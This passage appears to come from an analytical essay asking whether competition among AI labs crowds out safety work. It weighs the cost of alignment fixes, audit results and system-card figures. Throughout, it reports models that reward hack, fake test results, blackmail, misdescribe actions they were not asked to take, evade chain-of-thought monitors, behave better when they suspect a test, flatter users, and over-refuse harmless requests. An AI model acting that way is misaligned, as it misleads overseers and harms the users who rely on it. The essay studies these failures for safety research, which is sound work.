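The second bracket could even be negative. A customer who dislikes a monopolist's unreliable agent can only put up with it or do without, but in a competitive market the customer can switch. Competition could therefore make labs more careful about frequent failures, which customers notice, but less careful about rare ones.

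Holden Karnofsky, a former head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy who now works at Anthropic, denies that AI companies are trapped in a race they would all like to leave. In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he says many of the people involved want to go fast because they don't believe in the risks or don't mind them. If Anthropic dropped out, he says, those people would be delighted and would hire the talent it had been attracting. Even if everyone who shared his concerns avoided AI companies, he expects progress would slow only slightly.

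Karnofsky has a large financial interest in Anthropic through his wife, who co-founded the company, but his argument should still be judged on its merits. If a lab's leaders see no danger in rare failures, they won't spend months looking for them, with or without rivals. But competition may help explain why such people run so much of the industry, even if none of them feels forced to hurry. Karnofsky himself expects investment and talent to flow to whoever wants to win, which is close to the selection process that Hendrycks describes.

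The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, also asked whether other companies might slow down a little under less pressure. Karnofsky mostly estimated the effect on AI progress as a whole. His answer leaves open whether a lab would test for another month if a rival disappeared, which is the comparison that matters for the weak form of the claim. He rejects the idea that most competitors secretly want to stop. But he still sees competition as a real limit on safety, because he thinks the only way to be highly confident of safety would be to get out of the race dynamic and make everyone follow the same rules.

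### Whether there is anything definite to skip

A lab can only skip work that somebody knows how to do. If nobody knows how to make a very capable system's goals generalise safely, labs lack ideas more than time, and giving one three more months may achieve nothing. *How hard a problem is alignment* guesses that researchers have done about 10–20% of what alignment requires. Karnofsky says in the same interview that the science of making these systems safe is immature and may not succeed.

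According to Leike's *Alignment is not solved*, Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 trying to improve how people supervise models on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, where it is difficult to say what counts as a good answer. It made little progress, and Leike isn't sure why. The company did put in the time, so competition can't be the whole explanation for the lack of results.

But a lab can know what to do next without knowing how much work would be enough. Anthropic's search for the cause of the blackmail led to a gap in its safety training that it could fill, so a lab that skipped such a search would have skipped a specific piece of useful work. Transformer reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has written that the risk seems "very elastic to how much people try". If he is right, more effort is valuable long before anyone can say how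 much is enough. For rare failures, anyone defending the opposing view would have to show that further searching finds nothing, or finds only problems that nobody can fix.

Uncertainty about safety can also give competition more influence over the decision to release. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* predicts that the evidence about a very powerful system's safety will probably be ambiguous at deployment, so its developers would have to gamble or hold the system back. Most companies would presumably wait if the evidence of danger were clear, but a rival's upcoming release is more likely to sway the decision when the evidence could support either choice.

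### Developers who would share in the disaster

Katja Grace of AI Impacts questions whether racing would be in a developer's interest at all. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she compares three simple games between two players who can each build a powerful technology or refrain. Building costs 1 unit, and each player has 10 units to lose. In an ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. In what Grace calls a suicide race, building by either player destroys everything both of them own. In the mixed game there is a 50% chance of destruction, and otherwise the arms race proceeds as usual. One player's expected results are as follows:

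| | Arms race | Suicide race | 50% chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only you build | +9 | −11 | −1 |
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |
| Only the other builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the arms race, building is better whatever the other player does. In the suicide race, building is always worse, so having a rival gives nobody a reason to build. In the mixed game, as in Carlsmith's stag hunt, each player does best by copying the other.

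With her payoffs, a player who builds alone expects $9 - 20p$, where $p$ is the probability of destruction, and this is positive only when $p$ is below 45%. A player whose rival builds expects $-1 - 10p$ from building too and $-10$ from refraining, so building is better when $p$ is below 90%. Grace stresses that she made the payoffs up, and that extinction would be far worse than losing ten times the cost of building. With a larger loss, building alone would be worthwhile only at much lower values of $p$. The 90% threshold wouldn't change, because a rival who builds creates the same risk of destruction whether or not you build too.

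Grace also built a more detailed model in which safety work can help the other side. In one version, unaligned AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. Your opponent puts all its effort into speed, and if you put all of yours into safety, you lose any chance of finishing first. Half the benefit of your safety work reaches the opponent. The best strategy is still to work only on safety, because making the opponent's AI safer is worth more than the chance of winning yourself. Grace calls her models flawed and claims only that the case for racing is much less obvious than people think. She supports this with examples of restraint, such as countries barely pursuing human cloning even without a formal agreement.

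Grace's argument is strongest when the developer would suffer the disaster along with everyone else. Grace (2023) writes in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* that the final winner of such a race might be the AI. But like Carlsmith's version, her argument is weaker when the harm would fall mainly on outsiders, as it would in most failures of learned goals. Her detailed model also counts how good the future is for the world, a much broader objective than a company's profits.

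Developers must also believe in the danger before it can deter them. Karnofsky suspects that some people in AI would accept a 10% chance of destroying the world for a 10% chance of building the most successful business ever. In the simple game, a player would stop only at a risk far above 10%. Grace's argument would protect goal-generalisation work only if developers saw rare failures as a threat to themselves and thought the risk was high enough to outweigh the prize.

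### Whether the contest with China is a race

In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the American law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson reject the premise that the United States must beat China, which politicians often use to justify lighter safety rules. They argue that competition over AI isn't a race because it has no finish line. Leads also tend to be brief, because knowledge spreads through published research, staff who change employers, and copying. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and revealed little about how it worked, yet the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

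Arbel and Tokson also see few network effects in AI. A model doesn't become much more useful to each customer as others adopt it, so it is difficult for an early leader to keep the market. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let others catch up, even if a leader's AI systems could improve themselves. They acknowledge that leads can last in some fields, such as advanced chip-making equipment, where success depends on manufacturing experience that is hard to copy.

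If being first brings only a short advantage, waiting should cost a lab less. In the earlier worked example, rivals raised the cost of a three-month delay from $0.5 billion to $3 billion, while waiting was worth $1 billion to the lab. If more than four-fifths of the extra $2.5 billion in lost business eventually came back, the cost would drop below $1 billion and the lab would wait. But weak network effects also make it easier for customers to leave, so a late lab can lose business quickly even if it can win it back later.

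The professors' argument is mainly about rivalry between countries, and they expect normal competitive pressure between companies to continue. They think that if governments stopped treating AI as a race, labs would balance speed and safety more carefully, partly to avoid liability. That liability would have to be substantial and likely enough to justify searching for rare failures under distribution shift, which might never appear.

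Labs may skip safety tests because they believe they are in a race, even if they are not. Arbel and Tokson warn that talk of a race can create the competition it describes, and that labs can use it as an excuse to neglect safety. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, likewise denies that there is an AI arms race but warns that believing in one could lead competitors to cut corners on testing. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, describes how the same belief has persuaded policymakers in many countries to weaken safety oversight.

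## What it costs to make goals generalise

The crowding-out argument assumes that a lab must give up time, computing power or performance to make learned goals generalise safely. The amount matters too, because even a lab in a close race can spare an afternoon for a repair. Published figures suggest that a lab often has to give up little to repair a failure once somebody has found it. The resources needed to find failures that nobody has thought of are much harder to estimate.

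### Repairs in toy worlds

Langosco and colleagues found that their CoinRun agent ran to the end of each level and ignored the coin. They then trained new agents, varying how often the coin was placed at random. Moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels, without changing the reward, greatly improved the agents' pursuit of it in test levels, and moving it more often helped further. In the training levels where the coin is moved, an agent that runs past it earns nothing, so the training score distinguishes getting the coin from reaching the end.

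The training levels don't have to cover every position the coin might take. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level, the agent learned to find coins anywhere.

Training on more levels of the original kind is no substitute for varying the coin's position. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a standard agent that trained on 100,000 levels of the game CoinRun, with the coin always at the end. It got the coin in 59.13% of test levels where the coin could be elsewhere, and some of that was luck, since an agent running right will bump into many coins on the way.

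Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a piece of cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around that corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. A developer could hardly have guessed that one simple game would need only a little variety and another a lot, and would have had to find out by trying.

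In both games, the researchers knew which feature to vary because they had fixed it themselves. A developer who never suspected that the coin's position mattered would have had no reason to vary it, however easy that was.

### OpenAI's costs in 2022

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives early figures for InstructGPT, a language model. Training the largest version to imitate example answers took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one is a day of computing at a quadrillion operations per second), and training it with RL from human ratings took 60. Training GPT-3, the model it was built on, had taken 3,640. Together, the two kinds of alignment training used less than 2% as much computation as the original training.

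That percentage leaves out most of the expense. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike roughly guesses that developing InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much in total as developing GPT-3. This includes researchers' effort, the software and the people who rated answers. Most of this cost doesn't depend on the size of the model, so it would have been a smaller share of the total for a model ten times larger. But he adds that in practice companies spend more on aligning larger models because more is at stake.

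The delay also shrank. OpenAI needed about nine months to take GPT-3 through the whole process, but by December 2022 Leike thought the company could produce a pretty good model in three months, because it could reuse much of the data and code.

These figures are old, and they cover more than goal-generalisation work. Much of the money went on making a model that people would want to use, which OpenAI would have paid for anyway. Leike also warns against extrapolating the trend, because he expects existing techniques to stop working once models do tasks that people struggle to evaluate. A lab would then have to develop new methods before it could speed them up.

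### A few words in the training prompt

Some repairs to language models take about as little work as moving the coin. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) studies models that learn to "reward hack", or score well in training without doing the task properly. Models that learned to hack also became more misaligned in other tests, while models that never learned to hack did not. The hacking itself comes from a faulty reward, so it isn't strictly goal misgeneralisation. But its spread to other kinds of misconduct is a failure of generalisation, and a lab that checked only its training tasks could easily miss it.

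The remedy that worked was inoculation prompting, in which the researchers changed the training prompt to present hacking as acceptable. The idea is that a model which hacks with permission isn't learning to misbehave. Models trained this way still learned to hack, but their misalignment scores elsewhere were very similar to those of models that had never hacked.

The researchers also tried to teach the same lesson through synthetic documents, which are texts written to give a model a particular belief. The model seemed to absorb the belief that hacking was compatible with good conduct, and defended it under hostile questioning and in debate, but the misalignment still spread. Both measures had the same aim and looked sensible beforehand, so a lab could have learned which one worked only by training the models and testing them. Because the repair itself is so cheap, most of the expense is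 in checking that it works.

Inoculation also leaves part of the problem in place. If a coding agent still fakes its test results, its good behaviour in other respects is unlikely to reassure the customer.

### Automated repair

Anthropic has begun to automate the cycle of proposing a repair, training a model and checking the result. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave this job to agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. They chose ten failures that researchers already knew how to measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and power seeking. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading earlier research and sharing their results. The agents tested each proposed method with about 30 minutes of training on one high-end GPU.

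The agents tried to improve a small open model's scores on three to five benchmarks, or standard tests, at once. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{old score}}.$$

Chen and colleagues combined these shares with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. If a method closes 64% of the gap on one benchmark and 4% on another, its ordinary average is 34% but its geometric mean is 16%. The agents never saw the test questions, and they could not train the model to copy a stronger one.

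For all ten failures, the top method improved the model's score on another benchmark the agents knew nothing about. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. Similarly, Anthropic's training on near-copies of its blackmail test had failed to improve behaviour more broadly.

An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours comes to $960 per failure. The agents tested roughly 150 methods for each failure, which at half an hour per method adds 75 hours of GPU time. This is very little compared with what a frontier lab spends on a model, but it excludes the cost of building the benchmarks and the system that ran the agents.

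The agents also did well against people. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the failures and allowed up to eight hours for each. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could try repeatedly, and because picking the best of 150 noisy results makes the winner look better than it is.

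Repairs that take few resources can also be incomplete. In two sets of runs on sycophancy, the agents' unmodified system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap to a perfect score.

A smaller experiment came closer to what a frontier lab does. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 repair a more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

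The agent seems to have achieved most of the benefit of a long process with a tiny part of the effort, but the comparison overstates its success because it was working directly to raise its score on that audit, and the early version had already had some training relevant to alignment. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the gains would survive much more RL on other tasks, which matters because a frontier model may go through several more stages of training.

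Someone also has to check the agents. They cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases, usually by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. The monitors caught these cases, and none became a reported result. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that where people can't easily judge the quality of research, automated work may contain systematic errors that neither humans nor agents notice. Monitors may miss these errors too, and a lab could then be confident in a model that it has failed to align. Benchmarks provide a fairly independent check for the ten failures in Chen and colleagues' study, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents have nothing to improve against when a failure has no benchmark.

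### Lost performance, measured in computing power

A fix that takes an hour to make can still be a large burden if it makes the model worse at its job. Leike measures this burden, or tax, as the extra computing power needed to make up for the lost performance. If a model always has to produce two answers instead of one, the tax is 100%. Leike puts the tax at 40% for a model that needs four answers on 10% of its tasks, but by his definition it should be 30%, since the model would have produced one of the four answers anyway.

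Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, found losses far larger than a competitive company would want to accept. They trained a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, on 1,000 examples of harmful questions followed by refusals. One set, SafeChain, included long reasoning before the answer, while the other, DirectRefusal, included only a short, fixed thought before the refusal. Training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight GPUs.

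| | Average accuracy on reasoning tests | Harmful answers to harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal made the reasoning model much safer but left it less accurate than the ordinary model it was built from, which scored 40.8%. In effect, the safety training erased the accuracy gained from the reasoning training.

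Leike's measure can give a rough sense of how large these losses are. Suppose, unrealistically, that every answer has the same independent chance of being right, and that a free checker always recognises a right one. After SafeChain, a single answer is right 56.3% of the time, and at least one of two is right 80.9% of the time. The model could return to its original 63.4% by giving a second answer on about 29% of questions, which is a tax of 29%. After DirectRefusal, it would need about 2.6 answers per question, a tax of roughly 160%. The real taxes would probably be higher, because a model that gets a hard question wrong often repeats the mistake.

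Later work suggests that the trade-off is at least partly avoidable, though Huang and colleagues had concluded that it seemed unavoidable with this way of building a model. They had noticed that one model lost only about one percentage point on a science test when its safety examples came from a closely related model, and they guessed that familiar wording did less damage. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* by having a smaller model rewrite the safety examples in its own words before training on them. The original DirectRefusal examples had cut its reasoning accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%. With the rewritten examples it scored 48.7%, recovering about three-quarters of the loss, while its average safety score fell from 99.5% to 96.3%. On another set of examples, rewriting recovered only 3.4 points.

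Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, removed nearly all of the average loss by training for safety and reasoning together. At each step, their method computes two gradients, $g_s$ for safety and $g_r$ for reasoning. A gradient gives the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters. If the two conflict, so that their inner product $\langle g_s, g_r \rangle$ is negative, the method removes the conflicting part of the safety gradient:

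$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\langle g_s, g_r \rangle}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r.$$

The corrected direction $\tilde g_s$ still improves safety and, if the step is small enough, no longer harms reasoning. After the safety training, a 14-billion-parameter model's average score across tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge rose from 73.35 to 73.84, while a 7-billion-parameter model's fell from 65.50 to 64.82.

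Some drawbacks don't show up in the averages. On one of the coding tests, the smaller model's score fell from 39.76 to 33.73, a drop that a company selling a coding assistant would notice. Its refusals of harmless requests also rose from 4.67% to 22.33% even with the training Sun and colleagues added to prevent this, and to 47.67% without it. The requests in these tests often resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals, but a paying customer whose request is refused still doesn't get the help they paid for.

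The size of the tax therefore depends heavily on how a lab trains and what it measures. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of research on testing language models, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that more of one must mean less of the other.

All three experiments taught models to refuse harmful requests, which is easier to specify than pursuing the right goal in an unfamiliar situation. They show that careless safety training can ruin a good model and that better methods can avoid most of the damage, but they can't show how much performance a model would lose through work on goal generalisation. Chen and colleagues' repairs are closer to that work. The repairs largely preserved performance, partly because the researchers rejected any method that clearly lowered it. The researchers checked mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions,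 so a repair could have harmed other abilities without anyone noticing.

### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose a lab wants to show that its model seriously misbehaves in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% sure, the lab needs enough trials that a model failing at the rate $p$ would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

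$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure, and ruling out a rate of 1 in a million takes about three million.

The money and time needed for 300,000 trials depend on how long each one takes. At the $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid for an agent, one-hour tasks would cost $1.2 million, and 1,000 copies of the model could finish them in under two weeks. A frontier lab could afford that. If the failure appears only in tasks that take a week, the trials would cost about $200 million, and the same 1,000 copies would need almost six years. The lab could run more copies at once, but it would still have to wait at least a week for the first result.

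The lab also has to recognise a failure when it happens. If the software that grades the trials misses half of the failures, the lab needs twice as many trials. If it wrongly flags one harmless result in 1,000, somebody has to read about 300 false alarms for every 300,000 trials. If the lab retrains the model to fix a real failure, the old trials no longer count as evidence about the new model. The lab has to start the count again, so testing a repair can cost much more than making it.

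Rare failures happen often enough in practice to make this worthwhile. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of them. For the safest of the five models, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

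Angell and colleagues also reduced the number of samples needed. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, collect those answers, and then correct for the alteration by weighting each one. If the original model is half as likely as the altered one to give an answer, that answer counts half as much. The results matched those of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But the tester has to specify the harmful behaviour first, have a reliable judge for it, and be able to alter the model. Harmless-looking changes to the wording of a request could also shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may be a poor guide to another.

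Another approach is to extrapolate from small tests. Typical test sets contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers measured how likely each test query was to produce a bad answer, and found that the highest probabilities rose in a regular way as they added queries. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. This could save a lab a great deal of testing, provided that the test queries come from the same range of situations as those in actual use.

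### Situations missing from the tests

Distribution shift breaks that condition. The original CoinRun agent could pass 300,000 new levels with the coin at the right-hand end and still ignore the coin when it was placed elsewhere.

Even a small gap in test coverage can make the failure rate much higher than the tests suggest. Suppose 1 in every 1,000 situations in actual use is of a kind missing from the tests. The model might fail in all of those situations, so 300,000 clean trials would still be compatible with an overall failure rate of about 1 in 1,000, which is 100 times the rate the lab thought it had ruled out. Running ten times as many of the same trials would barely change this limit, but adding the missing kind of situation could reveal the problem almost at once.

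OpenAI has developed a way to test models in more situations without having to think of each one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes past conversations with users, removes the older model's reply and has the new model write another. OpenAI then searches these replies for new kinds of failure and estimates how often they will occur after release. In a study of GPT-5.4, some categories of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release. According to a forum post on the paper, the method predicted the direction of such changes correctly 92% of the time.

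Replaying real conversations needs less manual work than inventing test cases, so it should lower the cost of searching for failures. It works less well for agents that use software tools, because testers may have to reconstruct the files or websites the agent was using. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) adds that the method loses resolution when failures are rare enough. Past conversations also can't include situations that haven't arisen yet, and a model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested.

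The savings are also unevenly shared. OpenAI notes that the most informative data about how models behave is often available only to the labs that built them, because users' conversations are private. An outside evaluator, or a new company with few users, has to use public chat datasets or pay to create its own tests.

### What cheap repairs do to the decision to search

Repairing known failures is taking less money and staff time and causing less delay, at least where a good benchmark exists. The loss of performance also looks increasingly avoidable, though the evidence comes mostly from refusal training on fairly small models. The amount of testing needed to check for a rare failure in a given set of situations can be calculated, and better sampling is reducing it. But nobody can yet estimate how much work it would take to find the situations that belong in the set.

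The second premise of the crowding-out argument is therefore weak for failures a lab already knows about. A lab that can fix a known fault in two days has little to gain from leaving it in, even if a rival is about to release. Quick repairs should also make searching for faults more worthwhile, since the lab can promptly act on whatever it finds.

But the lab has to pay to search for failures before it knows whether there are any to repair. In the earlier worked example, the lab knew how much harm a delay would prevent. A real lab can estimate its lost sales fairly well, but it has no comparable estimate of what another month of searching would find. Under pressure from a rival, it could sensibly repair every failure it has found and still stop searching too soon.

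## Whether failures show before release

The fourth premise of the crowding-out argument is that customers can't tell a model that was thoroughly searched for failures from one whose developer stopped early. If they could, labs would have a commercial reason to keep searching. The premise holds for only some failures, so competition may give labs a reason to do some parts of goal-generalisation work but not others.

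### Lemons and credence goods

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to explain how hidden quality can ruin a market. The owner of a car knows whether it is sound or a "lemon" (a bad car). Buyers can't tell, so they offer only what the average car is worth. Owners of sound cars find that price too low and don't sell. The average car on sale is then worse, so buyers offer less, and more of the better cars leave the market.

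Something similar could happen to AI models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a customer would pay $100 a month for a model whose developer had searched it thoroughly for wrong goals, and $60 for the same model without the search. The search costs the developer $20 per customer and adds $40 of value, so it is worth doing. But customers who can't tell the two models apart, and who think half the labs have done the search, will pay $80 for either. A careful lab keeps $60 after paying for the search, while a careless one keeps $80. If the careful labs stop searching, customers come to expect unsearched models and pay $60, and nobody sells the searched model, even though customers would have been willing to pay for it.

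Competition would make labs neglect rare failures more because it raises the return on improving whatever customers compare. Customers' inability to see the search for these failures doesn't explain the effect by itself, since a lab without rivals couldn't charge for that search either. A lab that fears losing customers over broken code or needless refusals has a reason to move researchers onto those problems and away from rare failures. Economists have looked for the same shift in hospitals that compete for patients, who can compare waiting times more easily than death rates.

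The buyer of a used car learns its quality by driving it, so a dealer can offer a warranty or build a reputation. Those remedies work poorly for a credence good, whose quality the buyer may never learn even after using it. A driver whose mechanic has replaced a part may never know whether the old one needed replacing. An AI model is a credence good mainly in how it behaves in unfamiliar situations, because a programmer can check in an afternoon whether it writes working code and will probably learn within weeks whether it cheats.

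Labs also differ from Akerlof's car owners in that they don't fully know what they are selling, since a model may have failures they haven't found. But a lab knows how long it searched for failures and whether its testers were happy with the result, and its customers usually don't.

### What users and auditors caught

Customers could find out for themselves that Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to rig its coding tests. A programmer who read the code, or ran it on anything except the tests, could see that it didn't work properly.

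Leike reports in *Alignment is not solved* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude 4 models released in May, and that Opus 4.5 was better again in November. He relies mainly on automated audits, but says that users had the same impression. Anthropic's system card, or safety report, for a later model also has a separate section on reward hacking in coding. This is what one would expect if customers punish failures they can see, but it isn't proof, because Leike gives no figures for customers who left over the faked tests.

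Automated audits could extend this discipline to failures that customers are less likely to notice. One such audit, Petri, is Rinehart's main example of progress under competition. It starts each conversation from a short description of a situation, such as an AI model learning that its operator is about to shut it down, and gives scores from 0 to 1 for traits such as deceiving the user.

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a first round of tests of 14 models in 111 scenarios. Anthropic rated its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 the lowest-risk model overall, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored worst for deceiving users, at about 0.07 compared with about 0.01 for Sonnet 4.5.

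Three months later, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and newer models. Two auditing models ran every scenario against each model under test, and three judging models from different companies scored each of the 362 transcripts. Newer models did better than their predecessors on most measures. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best, and both rarely lied to users or helped with misuse. xAI's Grok 4 stood out for deception, because it often took actions nobody had asked for and then misdescribed them when questioned.

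Published comparisons can ease the lemons problem, as an independent inspection does for a used car, if buyers trust the inspector. Anthropic built Petri, a test in which its own model came first, and has since handed it to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, to make the results more credible to other companies. Labs can also inspect one another. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, and Anthropic found some concerning behaviour in every model from both companies, but no egregious misalignment. A rival has the expertise to find faults and a motive to publish them, although Anthropic couldn't read the private reasoning of OpenAI's models.

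Petri is weaker as a guide to rare failures. Anthropic treats the scores as relative, because the number of failures depends on which scenarios are used. The scenarios are also public, so a lab could train on them, but Anthropic's experience of training on near-copies of its blackmail test suggests that this would do little to improve behaviour elsewhere. After greatly reducing blackmail in the original tests, Anthropic used Petri to explore a wider range of simulated jobs and found new kinds of concerning behaviour. Dalton (2026) seems to describe the same study, and lists models from six companies and failures that include covert sabotage and helping with fraud. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls such tests nascent. Establishing whether a model will misbehave when it has the chance is much harder than establishing what it can do.

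Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and may behave better then than in ordinary use, so a good audit score can overstate a model's safety. Leike thinks this explains little of Anthropic's improvement in 2025, but he doesn't extend that claim to other companies' models. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's later finding that some kinds of misconduct became modestly more common when researchers suppressed the model's recognition that it was being tested.

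### OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely available model, in September 2026. The company advertises it as "our most aligned model" and tells customers they can delegate tasks to it with greater confidence. OpenAI evidently expects alignment to help sell it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test in which the model does office work with email, web browsers, sales software and similar applications. The testers deliberately gave the tasks ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but each could be finished safely. They counted outcomes such as leaked data and unapproved payments. They ran the test with and without a confirmation policy, which is instructions on when the model must stop and ask the user.

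| Share of tasks with a harmful outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind, without the policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Any kind, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions, with the policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Leaked data, with the policy | 8.8% | 4.5% |

Customers get the policy by default, so the fall from 8.0% to 3.0% is closer to what they would notice than the larger fall from 18.8% to 3.4%. OpenAI had trained Astra to take care over consequential actions and to follow such a policy, so the test shows that the training worked on the kind of problem it was meant for. The test is weaker evidence about problems that nobody anticipated.

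Two other tests come closer to unfamiliar situations, and they give different impressions. In the first, OpenAI took the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and planted an illegitimate shortcut to the answer in the surrounding computer system. OpenAI had not built training tasks to match this test. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did. In the second, AISI tested similar restraint by simulating a hacking exercise in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. When the rules didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions, such as trying to slip harmful code into an outside project, in 60 of 499 runs. When the rules prohibited internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500.

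A customer who had seen only OpenAI's perfect score could easily have assumed that Astra respects the limits of its task. The AISI result is also inconclusive, since Astra may have attacked because it suspected that the targets were simulated. OpenAI warns that seeing no failures in a test doesn't establish reliability in other settings. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that had three days with the model, declined to treat the low rates of misbehaviour it found as substantial evidence.

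OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. Its monitoring system flagged serious misconduct in 73 of Sol's replies (about 1 in 740) and 34 of Astra's (about 1 in 1,600). That is enough tasks for OpenAI to see that the rate roughly halved, but an ordinary customer would struggle to notice this. Suppose one customer gives Sol 1,000 similar tasks a month, another gives Astra the same number, and both notice every failure. If failures occur independently at these rates, the Astra customer has a 46% chance of seeing at least as many failures as the Sol customer in any given month.

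OpenAI's monitors look for signs of misconduct in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there, and when testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. This decline fits the lemons argument rather well, because customers would hardly notice it, whereas they would notice fewer unwanted payments. OpenAI released Astra anyway, reasoning that it was more likely to respect restrictions in the first place.

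But OpenAI disclosed the decline, is still investigating the cause, and extended its monitoring to all outside use of Astra with software tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says this monitoring carries a "significant compute cost". A lab that spent money only on what customers can see would not have extended it, though OpenAI also had its reputation to consider, because its agents had recently attacked another company, Hugging Face.

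### An update that users preferred

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. ChatGPT flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In a test described in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

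One cause of the sycophancy was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that people sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly, and that the update as a whole weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. The failure was largely one of a badly specified reward rather than goal misgeneralisation, but it is still useful evidence about what customers can detect, because OpenAI had asked some of them before the release.

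OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product. Those users seemed to like the new one. OpenAI's standard tests also looked good, but none of those it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

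The update reached everyone on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the old version, which took about a day.

Users' ratings had helped cause the problem, and their approval in the A/B test had helped get the update released. The quick reversal after users complained gives some support to the view that markets punish bad behaviour. But users evidently enjoyed the flattery in a few conversations and objected once it became widespread and extreme. A milder version might have passed the same test and drawn no complaints.

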